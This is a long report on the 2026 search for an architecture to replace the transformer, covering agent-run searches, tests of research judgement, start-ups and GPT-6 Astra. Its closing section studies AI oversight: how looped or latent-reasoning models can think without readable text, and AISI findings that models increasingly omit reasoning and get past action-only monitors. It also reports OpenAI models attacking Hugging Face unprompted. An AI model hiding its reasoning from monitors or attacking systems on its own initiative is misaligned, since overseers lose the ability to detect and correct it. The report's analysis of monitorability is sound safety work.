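Pepe, Lin and colleagues (2026) at Meta gave agents more freedom over the design. In *Agentic Discovery of Neural Architectures*, 11 agents arranged basic components, such as attention and Mamba layers, within a 24-hour budget. The agents tested networks with a few million parameters, and the researchers scaled the best arrangements up to as many as 3 billion. This produced 14 architectures. At a billion parameters, the best transformer among them improved accuracy by 2.4% over Meta's Llama 3.2, and the best hybrid by 3.8%, according to Scripps AI Enablement's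 *AIRA (AIRA-Compose and AIRA-Design)*. People have achieved about as much by designing architectures by hand, since the best Mamba-3 beat Lahoti and colleagues' transformer by 4% in relative terms.

One of the agents' transformers also reportedly "scales" 54% faster than Llama 3.2. If this refers to the exponent of the scaling curve, the change in slope would be bigger than the transformer's over the LSTM, and it would be the most important result of any of these searches. But a slope fitted to a few small models is unreliable, and nobody has published a large training run that confirms it. When the agents had to write new attention mechanisms instead of arranging existing layers, their best designs came within 2.3% and 2.6% of the best human ones on two long-text tests.

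*Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures* (Liu, An and colleagues, 2026) describes an October 2026 experiment in which 16 copies of GPT-6 Astra, the strongest model yet used for such a search, looked for new designs. Each copy was given a different scientific background, such as dynamical systems or adaptive filtering. The copies kept private notes, shared their results and took turns proposing designs, and those whose ideas had recently worked got more turns. In 80 rounds they tested 63 designs at 150 million parameters.

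The winner, Context-First DeltaNet, adds a list of numbers to the memory table of Gated DeltaNet-2, a recent human design. The list contributes the same background information to every query, while the table's answer depends on the query. When the two together predict a value wrongly, the layer corrects the list first, then uses the table to fit the remaining error. Four of the copies contributed to the idea, and one reversed another's change after finding that it had hurt recall. In a search without the different backgrounds, the best design scored about half as high on the search's own measure, though this compares only two searches.

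### Wins that shrink

The main obstacle is that an advantage in a small network often shrinks or disappears in a large one. In 2022, Yi Tay and colleagues at Google compared ten architectures at several sizes and found that the ranking changed with size. Context-First DeltaNet shows a milder version of the problem. The table compares it with Gated DeltaNet-2 at both sizes, with equal compute at each.

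| Test | Old, 150 million | New, 150 million | Old, 1.3 billion | New, 1.3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on Wikipedia text (lower is better) | 34.93 | 33.84 | 16.05 | 15.74 |
| Common-sense questions (%) | 43.60 | 43.29 | 52.65 | 54.53 |
| Finding facts hidden in a text (%) | 25.79 | 29.76 | 66.86 | 67.29 |

The new design's lead in finding hidden facts was 21 points on the quick version of the test that guided the search, but fell to 4 points on the full test and to 0.4 points in the larger model. Its lead on common-sense questions grew, so it still had an advantage at the larger size. On Kaplan and colleagues' curve, its better perplexity at 1.3 billion parameters matches the gain from using about 1.15 times the compute. Liu, An and colleagues compared it only with other linear-attention models.

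Part of the shrinkage comes from selecting the ideas with the highest scores. Suppose a thousand ideas have no effect, and scores vary randomly between training runs with a standard deviation of about half a point. The best of the thousand will still score about 1.6 points above the baseline, because the highest of a thousand random draws is about 3.2 standard deviations above the average. A second run exposes most of these flukes, so searches that skip it will keep many false improvements.

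The remaining shrinkage is real and harder to deal with. Some changes help with a weakness that small networks have but large ones don't. The opposite mistake is also possible, and nobody would notice it, because a small-scale search would discard a design that, like the transformer in Gundlach and colleagues' fits, pulls ahead only with more compute.

One way to predict how a promising design will perform at larger sizes is to test it at several smaller ones and extrapolate the curve. *Composer*, an earlier search framework, does this with mixtures of attention and other components, and Pepe and colleagues built on the same approach. It is much better than relying on results from a single size, but small errors in the slope lead to larger errors the further the curve is extrapolated. Estimates of the transformer's gain in 2023 had this problem.

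A gain as large as the one Altman described should be easier to detect. The transformer's measured 26-fold advantage over the LSTM appeared with a quarter of the compute of one of ASI-Arch's small tests. A successor that behaved the same way would stand out in such tests, unless a filter discarded it as a bug. The thousands of small tests so far are therefore weak evidence that no such design exists among those similar to linear attention. None of these searches tested for advantages that appear only with long texts, in reinforcement learning or after months of use, so they provide no evidence about designs with those advantages.

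### Choosing the next experiment

A searcher with better judgement needs fewer tests, so it can run more of them at large sizes. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) measured how well a model designs experiments and draws conclusions once it is given a problem, which is one part of that judgement. They wrote eight AI research tasks, some of which involve pretraining language models. The model being tested only described experiments, and the same coding agent always ran them, on one H100 chip with a limit of 40 hours of computing. Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 experts, at least two for each task, and used the best human attempt as the standard.

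If the expert needs 40 hours to reach a score and the model needs 20, the model's multiplier is 2. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), at about $280 a run compared with $9,100 for the experts. The best models' multiplier had doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before then. The pace changed two months before Altman's talk, so his "finally" was well timed, although models were still well behind the experts then. Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, had a multiplier of 0.14 on four of the tasks, so it needed about seven times as much computing as the best expert.

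The quality of the models' final results rose more slowly, doubling every 14.6 months with no sign of acceleration. Jaffe and Sherburn also had a model classify 540 of the submissions by originality. Most tuned a known recipe or combined published parts, a few altered a part, and none contained a component new to the literature. The human experts didn't invent a component either, and only 8% of their submissions altered a part. The result shows that a model can score very well on TasteVal without the kind of originality that a new architecture would need. It doesn't show that people are more original, because forty hours on one chip may be too little for invention.

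Two other findings are relevant to architecture search. The strongest experts began by measuring how much results varied between identical runs, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated a run, which makes it easier to mistake a chance result for an improvement. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, the multiplier of Claude Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With so few tasks the drop could be chance, but if it is real it matters, because researchers looking for a new architecture often have to decide for themselves what to measure.

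TasteVal doesn't test how well models choose problems, and the evidence on that is less favourable to them. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared more than 90,000 AI-written proposals with the papers that researchers in the same areas went on to publish. The proposals matched the papers' general directions but fell well short on concrete approaches. However, this test favours ideas that many researchers already pursue, so a 2016 proposal to build a translator from attention alone might have scored badly. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models which of two AI safety proposals experienced researchers preferred. Claude Fable 5 agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and about 77% for other researchers.

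METR found a similar split. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) used much longer and more open-ended tasks than before to update METR's estimates of how long a task models can complete and how fast that length is doubling. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reported that some abilities were still improving exponentially. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data and found that the doubling time held up well, but that the task lengths could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Models did worse on tasks that call for judgement. Newsroom America reported that when METR asked models to design new evaluations, METR's staff found none of the results useful. Designing a good evaluation is quite similar to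 designing a good test for a new architecture.

None of this rules out a discovery that a company has kept secret. Earlier in November, METR examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's conclusion that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because it might help competitors. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether a new architecture contributed to the acceleration. Start-ups such as Core Automation, which is looking for alternatives to current methods, have the same reason for secrecy.

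### OpenAI's research intern

In October 2025, Altman set OpenAI the goal of building an automated research intern by September 2026. The company announced on 6 September 2026 that it had met the target. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines an intern as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Fortune noted that the claim rests on the company's own metrics.

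The definition is modest, and OpenAI's figures make it believable. By mid-August, its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* pointed out that this number measures running time, not results, so it shows how much work OpenAI delegates rather than how many people the agents could replace. The agents also need supervision. Over the previous six months, more than half of their successes on tasks that would take a person four to eight hours had involved at least one human intervention.

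An intern of this kind could run most of ASI-Arch's loop, probably better than ASI-Arch does, but it would not decide what to look for. Very little of what OpenAI's agents wrote was high-level planning, and people still set the research priorities and judged which ideas to pursue. OpenAI's next target is an automated AI researcher by March 2028, a few months before the Stanford students Altman spoke to are due to graduate.

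## What laboratories did and what models achieved, April to December 2026

Between April and December 2026, several start-ups were trying to replace the transformer, and OpenAI hired one of the transformer's inventors to lead research on architectures. AI systems also solved famous problems in mathematics and scored close to 100% on some tests during this period. OpenAI attributes its own progress to familiar methods, but the leading companies disclose so little about their models that outsiders can't tell how much a change of architecture contributed.

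### Core Automation

Jerry Tworek, who helped develop OpenAI's reasoning models, left the company after seven years in January 2026, a few weeks before Altman's talk. He said OpenAI no longer had room for the fundamental research he wanted to do. In April he launched Core Automation. According to The Decoder's *Ex-OpenAI researcher Jerry Tworek launches Core Automation*, the company is working on learning algorithms that go beyond pretraining and reinforcement learning, and on architectures that scale better than transformers. Since the transformer also seems to have scaled better than the LSTM, Tworek is looking for much the same thing as Altman.

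Tworek used to think that large-scale reinforcement learning was the last missing piece, and in 2024 he thought AGI might arrive in 2025. The Chinese technology site 机器之心's *离开OpenAI和Google后，两位大模型核心负责人决定卷下一代架构* (2026) explains why he changed his mind. Models' test scores kept rising, but their reliability in ordinary use did not improve as much. Researchers choose the tasks they train a model on and then test it on similar tasks, so the scores are bound to improve. In Tworek's view, the model doesn't learn from experience itself. When users run into a new kind of failure, the laboratory has to collect examples and retrain the model.

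A finished model can take in new information in two ways, and Tworek finds both inadequate. A user can put the information in the prompt, but the model loses it when the context fills up or the session ends. A developer can continue training the parameters, but this takes a lot of data and can destroy older skills. Tworek wants the architecture itself to contain a rule for how to learn. This resembles the experiment in which Tandon and colleagues trained a model in advance to learn well from a document, except that their model returned to its original parameters afterwards.

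His co-founder Rohan Anil, who helped lead pretraining for Google's Gemini, objects instead that a transformer's few dozen to a hundred layers are too few for hard problems. He regards visible reasoning as a slow and expensive workaround, and says a design is worthless if it runs badly on real chips. The founders don't insist on abandoning the transformer, so even if they succeed, people may argue about whether they have replaced it.

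Tworek's change of mind deserves some weight because he helped build the method he now finds insufficient. But his forecast for 2025 was wrong, he has a company to fund, and his main complaint concerns learning after release, which might not need a new architecture.

Tworek has a plausible explanation of why nobody has replaced the transformer. In an interview described by 许 in *前OpenAI研究副总裁：人类研究员的时间还剩2年，整个AI研究迅速走向自动化*, he said that testing a new architecture used to take too much effort. The code was hard to write, and even after a small success, a researcher had to persuade managers to provide a large amount of compute. Coding agents have made writing the code easy. Tworek said that cutting an experiment from a month to a day would make it 30 times faster.

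That is true only if the computing gets faster too. Suppose a 30-day experiment consists of 25 days of writing and fixing code and 5 days of training. If agents cut the 25 days to one, the experiment takes 6 days, a 5-fold acceleration. At larger sizes, training takes up more of the time, so agents help less. Tworek also concedes that agents are still poor at open-ended exploration, which agrees with the tests of their research judgement. He expects people to matter in AI research for at least two more years.

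Core Automation raised $100 million in its first round at a valuation of $1 billion, from investors that reportedly included Nvidia, according to Sacra's *Core Automation*. In May it was discussing a round at about four times that valuation, and on 13 August Axios (2026) reported a filing in which the company sought up to $500 million. Another start-up, Flapping Airplanes, has raised $180 million to build models that learn from far less data, perhaps without gradient descent, the method that nearly all neural networks use to adjust their parameters. Flapping Airplanes estimates that people need between 100,000 and a million times less data to learn than current models do, according to The Decoder's *Two startups want to replace how AI learns*. Tworek is aiming for models that need a hundred times less data than current ones.

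These sums are large for young companies but small for the AI industry. Brockman has said that OpenAI will spend $50 billion on computing in 2026. At that rate, Core Automation's first $100 million would last OpenAI about 18 hours. Developing the transformer took few chips, so a small laboratory may well be able to find its successor. But the laboratory would probably need a much richer partner to show that the new design still outperforms the transformer at the size of a leading model.

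### Shazeer joins OpenAI

On 17 June, The Information reported that Noam Shazeer, one of the inventors of the transformer, was joining OpenAI, and he confirmed it the next day. Shazeer had been a technical co-lead of Gemini (Neowin, *Google Gemini co-lead Noam Shazeer is leaving for OpenAI*, 2026). Google had brought him and his team back in 2024 through a $2.7 billion deal with Character.AI, the chatbot company he co-founded. Altman called him "one of the people I have most wanted to work with". Shazeer leads architecture research at OpenAI, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Hires Google AI Veteran Noam Shazeer After $2.7B Character.AI Deal*.

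Shazeer's job there is both to explore new architectures and to keep developing the transformer, according to 龙 in *谷歌天才研究员Shazeer跳槽OpenAI，被誉为“Transformer之父”*. Much of his past work is of the second kind. He led early research on mixture-of-experts networks in 2017, and in 2019 he proposed letting all the queries in a layer share one set of keys and values. Llama uses a milder version of that idea to shrink its cache.

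One of Marcus's readers had said that a real concession would show up in what a company funds. Four months after his bet, Altman hired Shazeer, who was about as well qualified as anyone to look for the new architecture. OpenAI evidently takes the search seriously. But it would also want Shazeer if it were sure transformers would reach AGI, since even a modest improvement is worth a great deal at its level of spending. And OpenAI is unlikely to have asked him to keep improving the transformer if it had given up on it.

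### The start-ups in August

MIT Technology Review's *These startups are chasing the next big thing in LLMs*, published on 10 August, describes five companies that are changing or replacing parts of the transformer. The table gives the main result each company reports.

| Company | What it changes | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Subquadratic | Attention reads only selected tokens | Rivals leading models on a handful of tasks, including search and coding |
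| Manifest AI | A rolling summary replaces attention | Rivals some versions of Alibaba's Qwen |
| Liquid AI | Four-fifths of the network uses its own "liquid" design | Matches models four times as large |
| Inception | Diffusion writes many tokens at once | Matches some GPT-4 models at ten times the speed |
| Pathway | Compressed memory replaces attention | Solves over 97% of some 250,000 very hard Sudoku puzzles |

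Most of these companies are selling speed and low running costs, which is a good business. Inception's chief executive, Stefano Ermon, says "intelligence per dollar" is what counts in the end. But Inception's comparison is with models from 2023, and none of these results shows a large saving in training compute.

Manifest AI's method makes such a saving especially hard to measure. The company can replace the attention in an existing transformer with little retraining, and the model can keep most of what it learned. Manifest AI demonstrated this by converting the coding model StarCoder into PowerCoder. But others had already trained StarCoder with attention, so the conversion can't show that the new design would cost less to train from scratch.

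Liquid AI comes closest to making a claim about efficiency. If its models matched others four times their size after training on the same text, the compute-equivalent gain would be about 4. But the larger models come from other companies, which use different data and training methods, so the architecture may account for little of that gain. Liquid AI also uses an AI system to choose the mixture of layers in its models, which makes it one of the few companies known to sell models designed partly by automated search. Like most published searches, the system combines known kinds of network.

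Pathway's Sudoku result is weaker evidence about the transformer's future than it seems, though it is striking that several leading language models solved none of the puzzles. Liu's tiny looped network did about as well on very hard Sudoku puzzles, so small specialised networks can do well at Sudoku without being good at much else. Pathway's chief executive, Zuzanna Stamirowska, admits that an ordinary language model could read about Sudoku and write a program to solve it. In a September interview with Lorica (2026), *What Comes After Transformers?*, she still presented the company's work as a push beyond transformers, towards models that reason without words and learn from experience.

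MIT Technology Review also overstates the problem most of these companies are trying to solve. It calls the growing number of comparisons in attention the main reason language models use so much power, and gives a 10,000-word document as an example. By Kaplan and colleagues' formula, those comparisons would add only about 14% to the operations a model with Llama 3.1 70B's width needs for a document of that length. They make up most of the operations only in much longer texts.

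More candidates appeared in the first days of December. Dotson reported that Subquadratic will refine one of them, Savant, with 20 partner companies. On 5 December, Benchmark.pl's *AI potrafi poprawić samą siebie. To może zmienić przyszłość sztucznej inteligencji* (2026) described an open language model that analyses its own mistakes and modifies its own parameters. This is close to what Tworek wants, but a transformer can change its parameters too. Live Science's *New kind of AI uses a fresh approach to reasoning* described a system whose developers say it costs up to 11 times less to run than a leading OpenAI model. Lower running costs can come from a smaller model or better software, and they don't measure how efficiently the model learned. None of these announcements includes evidence of a training gain close to the one the transformer brought.

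### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. Brockman called it a "generational leap". According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, the training run was OpenAI's largest so far, used more than 100,000 chips in Texas, and was the first in which other models played a significant part in supervision.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits the model to years of research and large investments in pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment (making a model do what its developers and users intend). It does not list architecture among these factors. The table compares Astra's scores with those of GPT-5.6 Sol, the company's previous leading model. All scores are percentages except those in the last row, which are from an index that the independent firm Artificial Analysis calculates from many tests.

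| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar interactive puzzles (ARC-AGI-3) | 7.8 | 99.9 |
| Research-level mathematics (FrontierMath Tier 4) | 83.0 | 97.6 |
| Finding several items in 512,000 to 1 million tokens (MRCR v2) | 73.8 | 96.3 |
| Scientific computing tasks (Terminal-Bench Science) | 22.4 | 64.6 |
| Professional workflows (AutomationBench) | 18.1 | 41.4 |
| Software engineering (DeepSWE) | 72.7 | 74.1 |
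| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 94.6 | 96.0 |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 60.9 | 61.2 |

Astra improved greatly on some tests but barely on the overall index, where Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 led with 65.7. The software engineering test left plenty of room for improvement, though the science questions left little. A better architecture for pretraining would probably have raised most scores, as Chinchilla's better balance of parameters and text did. The uneven gains look more like the result of training on particular kinds of task, and OpenAI says it trained Astra specifically for professional work. This is only a guess from the pattern of scores, and an architecture that mainly helped with long texts or long tasks could produce a similar pattern.

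ARC-AGI-3 is the most relevant test for the argument about learning, because its puzzles put a model in an unfamiliar environment where it has to work out what to do. Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, said that Astra had used its actions more efficiently than the human baseline on 96% of the levels. Some of the jump may come from the surrounding software, because OpenAI changed two settings for Astra's run. Even so, a model can evidently learn a new task quickly while it is in use. Tworek's complaint about long-term learning still applies, because the model loses what it learns unless something stores it.

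OpenAI also has a simple remedy for part of that complaint. In Codex, its coding product, Astra can keep written notes when its context fills up and search earlier contexts for details missing from the notes. Older models repeatedly compressed everything into one summary and lost some detail each time. Notes work with any architecture and let a model look up why a repair failed last week, though they can't give it a new skill in the way that changing its parameters might.

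The long-text result also weakens part of the start-ups' case. Dotson wrote in December that leading models accept a million tokens but aren't accurate when the context is full. Astra found 96% of what it was asked for in texts of roughly that length, at least in OpenAI's own test. Cost is still a good reason to want a different kind of attention, but accuracy in this sort of retrieval is a weaker reason than it was in the spring.

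Little is public about Astra's architecture beyond the report that it loops some of its layers. Comparing it with Sol can't reveal much more, because OpenAI also kept Sol's architecture, parameter count and training methods secret, according to *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Family, New Ways to Train Robots, Models Invoking Models*. Shazeer is very unlikely to have designed Astra, since he arrived only 11 weeks before its release.

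If each of 100,000 chips did 10¹⁵ useful operations a second for 100 days, the run would have used about 9 × 10²⁶ operations, roughly 40 times Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4. OpenAI hasn't published the length of the run, so the true figure could easily be several times higher or lower. A new architecture with a 90-fold gain, the transformer's estimated advantage at 2017 levels of compute, would exceed the estimated 40-fold increase.

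### New mathematics

When OpenAI released Astra, it also published two results on the gaps between prime numbers that the model had helped to obtain. In early November, a research system from an organisation called PSI proved a 2008 conjecture about when quantum computers can be much faster than ordinary ones. The system ran on an unreleased Anthropic model and had the proof by its third day, according to *Quantum proof marks a threshold as Anthropic's pace doubles* (Linford, 2026). A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, also found with AI, followed later that month. The hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, was probably the most famous open problem in mathematics.

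At Cambridge in 2023, Altman doubted that a model trained to imitate human text would make discoveries of this kind, although his example was physics. AI systems have now made them in mathematics. His doubt about imitation alone may still have been justified, because later models were also trained with a great deal of reinforcement learning. Mathematics suits that training unusually well, since a program can check many answers and even whole proofs. New physics would usually need experiments, which are slower and give less certain answers.

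The results refute the claim that progress had stopped in 2025. If the models behind them are ordinary transformers, the results also show that the architecture can support original work at the highest level in at least one field, which would be strong evidence against the view that transformers can only recombine what people have written. If a company had replaced the transformer without announcing it, the same proofs would support Altman's prediction. Mathematicians can verify every line of a proof without learning which architecture was used to produce it.

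### Could a successor already be in use?

We would expect OpenAI's silence whether or not it had found a much better architecture, because a company with one would have good reason to keep it secret. But a gain as large as the one the transformer brought would be hard to hide in a released model.

Under Hoffmann and colleagues' formula for the loss, 90 times the compute cuts the avoidable part roughly in half if parameters and text stay in balance. Chinchilla scored 8 points higher than Gopher on MMLU with an avoidable loss only about a fifth lower. A company with a 90-fold efficiency advantage could therefore use the same compute as its rivals to build a far better model, or build a similar model at a small fraction of the training cost.

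The September scores give no sign that anyone had such a lead. On the Artificial Analysis index, Claude Fable 5.1 scored 65.7, Astra scored 61.2, and Gemini 3.8 Flash, from Google's cheaper line of models, scored 58.7. OpenAI came second to Anthropic on the index even though it was using more chips than ever.

It seems unlikely that a model available to the public in September contained a transformer-sized pretraining gain that only one company had, though the argument for this has gaps. All the leading companies might have found the same improvement, since researchers often change employers, as Shazeer has. A company might have a new design that works in small models but not yet have trained a large one. And the index could miss an advantage that appears only over months of use.

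### Disagreement about timing

Brockman told reporters at Astra's launch that he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI. Asked whether Astra might mark its arrival, he said, "I think it might be about this model." He left users to decide whether Astra met the definition of AGI. In April he had said that text models would go all the way to AGI, so he was in effect saying, five months later, that his prediction had come true.

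OpenAI's traditional definition of AGI requires it to outperform people at most economically valuable work. Astra's 41% on AutomationBench does not appear to meet that standard, though it is hard to be sure without knowing how people would score. Even if everyone agreed that Astra was AGI, that wouldn't settle whether AGI needs a new architecture, because someone who counts a network with looped layers as a new architecture could say that Astra had needed one.

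Google DeepMind's leaders still described AGI as a future development. The Free Press Journal reported in October that Hassabis expected it within two to three years and was "updating nearer and nearer". He defines AGI as a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. He has proposed testing for it by training a model only on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it could derive general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. The news site Digg reported that on 25 November his co-founder Shane Legg put the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at over 50%, with a provisional estimate of 65%.

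The three men are predicting different things, so their forecasts conflict less than they seem to. A system that can do most office work might still fail Hassabis's test. In December 2025 he suspected that AGI would need one or two more breakthroughs. If he still thinks so, his shorter timetable means he expects those breakthroughs soon, as well as progress from scaling.

In a 2026 essay called "New Paradigms Won't Save You", Scott Alexander argued that the need for a new paradigm would give little reason to expect a long delay. He thought the laboratories were fairly content to scale while scaling worked. If it stopped working, they would all set their researchers to looking for a new paradigm at once, and would probably find one if it existed. In 2022 he had thought it more likely than not that AGI would need another paradigm shift, so he wasn't assuming that the transformer is enough.

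The small sums going to start-ups support Altman's premise that most of the effort is still going elsewhere. But a sudden change of priorities might not speed up the search as much as he suggests. Hassabis says that half of Google DeepMind's effort already goes into innovation, so moving the other half would only double it. More researchers can try more ideas at once, but each design still has to be tested in a small model, then a larger one, then a full training run, and adding people can't do much to shorten that sequence.

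The researcher Steven Byrnes has a more basic objection to the idea that laboratories can fix what is missing as they go. He argues that learning to imitate people doesn't make a model a true continual learner. He also believes, but has not argued, that developers can't make it one by changing the later stages of its training. One reply is that companies haven't tried very hard because continual learning isn't yet worth the trouble. They release new models every few months, so a business that let its own copy learn on the job would have to start again with each release or keep using an outdated model that had learned the job. By that account, continual learning will become attractive when new releases are no longer so much better than the old ones.

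Tworek disagrees with the companies about the order of priorities, but only slightly about the date. He predicts that in two years AI will run the whole cycle of AI research, from forming a hypothesis to testing it. If he is right, AI would continue the search for a better architecture without him, whether or not his company had found one by then. Legg's forecast leaves only the 13 months until 2028 for someone to find a new architecture, test it at increasing sizes and train a leading model with it. Since he gives AGI a 65% chance by then, he probably doesn't think it requires a successor to the transformer.

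## What a new architecture would mean for human oversight

When a model reasons in words, people and monitoring programs can read its reasoning. Developers rely on this to catch misbehaviour and work out why it happened. This is possible partly because of the transformer's design, and some possible successors would not allow it. A far more efficient architecture would also weaken laws that identify powerful models by their training compute.

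Being able to read a model's reasoning has already mattered. In July 2026, several OpenAI models attacked the company Hugging Face on their own initiative. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a think tank, said that the models' visible reasoning was one of the only ways to piece together what had happened (cited in Kahn, 2026, *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"?*). OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reports that monitoring this kind of reasoning can also be far more effective than monitoring only what a model does.

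### Why long reasoning passes through words

A transformer computes in one direction, from its first layer to its last. Attention lets a token draw on earlier tokens, but each layer can use only what the layers below it have produced. A result that first appears in layer 60 can reach layer 61 of a later token, but not layer 20. It can return to the lower layers only through a token the model writes.

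Suppose a model has 100 layers and is given a problem with 5,000 steps, where each step depends on the one before and takes one layer. The model can do at most 100 steps before it has to write a token. The 5,000 steps need at least 50 passes through the layers, so the reasoning must pass through a written token at least 49 times before the answer. Real models write far more tokens than this minimum.

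*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025), which has co-authors from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, concludes that a transformer must use its written reasoning as working memory on sufficiently hard tasks. This doesn't guarantee that people can understand the reasoning. So far they mostly can, because models learned to write from human text. On easier tasks, a model may write out its reasoning only because it tends to, and that tendency could disappear without any change of architecture.

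### What a loop removes

A looped model runs some of its layers again on their own output, so it can return to an earlier layer without writing anything. Other designs take the list of numbers from the last layer and feed it into the first layer in place of a token. In outline, the three kinds of model work like this:

- **Transformer:** question → layers → written word → layers → written word → layers → answer
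- **Looped model:** question → layers → same layers → same layers → answer
- **Model that feeds its numbers back:** question → layers → list of numbers → layers → list of numbers → layers → answer

If the 100-layer model ran all its layers twice for each token, the 5,000-step problem would need at least 24 written tokens instead of 49. If it ran them 50 times, it would need none. A model that feeds its numbers back into itself has no fixed limit on how many steps it can take without writing a token. Safety researchers call this sort of unwritten reasoning "neuralese". *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) explains the term for general readers.

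State-space models such as Mamba carry a memory forward, but they are less of a worry for oversight than they may seem, because they still have to write out long reasoning as text that people can read. Mamba trains in parallel by collapsing many updates into one, and for the same reason it can't use its memory to carry out a long series of calculations that each depend on the last. In 2024 William Merrill and colleagues showed that such models have much the same limits as transformers on strictly sequential problems. An LSTM doesn't have this limit, because it passes the previous hidden state through its gates at every step.

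Text diffusion models, at least in their basic version, should also keep much of this visibility because they pass only a partly filled text from one round to the next. However, a reader would have to follow words that appear out of order.

### A warning and a promise

Korbak and colleagues warned that models with latent reasoning "might not need to verbalize any of their thoughts". They advised developers to consider this before going ahead with a new architecture, and to document their decision in the system card, the safety report that accompanies a release. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, was one of the co-authors.

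Fourteen months later, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in 'Astra' Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that OpenAI had used loops in GPT-6 Astra. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote that if the report was true, the company seemed to be violating "one of the few redlines" in the industry. Pachocki answered that OpenAI had limited the technique to keep the reasoning legible. His comparison with GPT-4 allows at most a doubling of depth, which would reduce the number of written tokens in the example above from 49 to 24. Outsiders can't check the comparison because OpenAI has not published the depth of either model.

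Pachocki's answer calmed some of the critics. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind said that he wasn't too worried about a model with twice GPT-4's effective layers, but that a gradual slide towards many loops would be very bad, according to *Astra is hard to monitor*. In Meta's tests, the benefit of looping had almost levelled off by five passes, so companies currently have little reason to add the dozens of loops that would hide long reasoning. They would have much more reason if someone found a way past that plateau.

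OpenAI also pledged in Astra's system card that it "will not accept further degradation of monitoring beyond a limit" unless it has new ways to show that a model is aligned. OpenAI did not say what the limit is, so nobody outside the company could tell whether a later model had crossed it. Korbak, who had joined OpenAI by then, hoped for a firmer commitment, in which the leading laboratories would jointly promise never to train a frontier-scale model whose reasoning they could not monitor.

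### Less to read, even without a new design

Visible reasoning is becoming less informative for reasons that have little to do with architecture. *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, introduced a May 2026 report on how oversight could get worse, for which AISI interviewed 25 experts. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that by December, its tests of new models showed that several of the properties that make monitoring possible were weakening. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind that post, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some were weakening faster than they had expected.

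AISI found that recent models can do more without writing out their steps and are better at omitting things from their written reasoning when told to. In simulated tests, they also more often got past monitors that saw only their actions. AISI still considers monitoring useful. The tests measured what models can do under instruction, so they don't show how often models hide anything in ordinary use.

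AISI measured reasoning without words by giving models mathematics problems and having them answer directly. Astra solved problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, while the best earlier model tested solved problems that would take the student about 6 minutes, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026). When Astra came out, AISI had warned that an earlier version of this estimate might be too high because some of the problems could have been in the model's training data.

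The loops probably explain only part of this jump. With three passes instead of one, Thinking Machines Lab's research model could do tasks 2.3 times as long without writing. Astra improved by a factor of nearly 7. If loops helped Astra as much, something else accounts for the remaining factor of about three. This estimate is rough because the two tests differ.

Ordinary progress in pretraining probably makes models harder to monitor through their visible reasoning. Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) studied each stage of model development at OpenAI in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* They found that models with lower perplexity after pretraining reason better without words, and that some architectural changes also improve this ability. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase a model's control over what it writes.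 Both abilities are imperfect proxies for monitorability, but Wang and colleagues expect models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they get more intelligent. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) gives more evidence of the link with perplexity and asks all the leading laboratories to publish their own figures.

If lower loss makes models better at reasoning without words, the architecture Altman predicts would be better at it too, provided it reached a much lower loss. This would be true even if it had no loops and still had to pass every long calculation through written tokens. The longest chains of reasoning would stay visible, but more tasks would be short enough for the model to do without writing out its reasoning.

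In *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*, the machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka (2026) examined whether Astra's loops were hiding its reasoning. He thinks a more capable model writes less because it makes fewer mistakes and backtracks less, according to 华尔街见闻's *万字详解GPT-6 Astra，Sebastian Raschka带你读懂循环Transformer与隐藏的思维链*. He points out that one smaller model in the GPT-5.6 family needed 80% more tokens than Sol for similar results, yet nobody called Sol harder to interpret. *Astra is hard to monitor* disagrees, arguing that the decline is too large to fit the earlier trend, so greater ability can't be the whole explanation.

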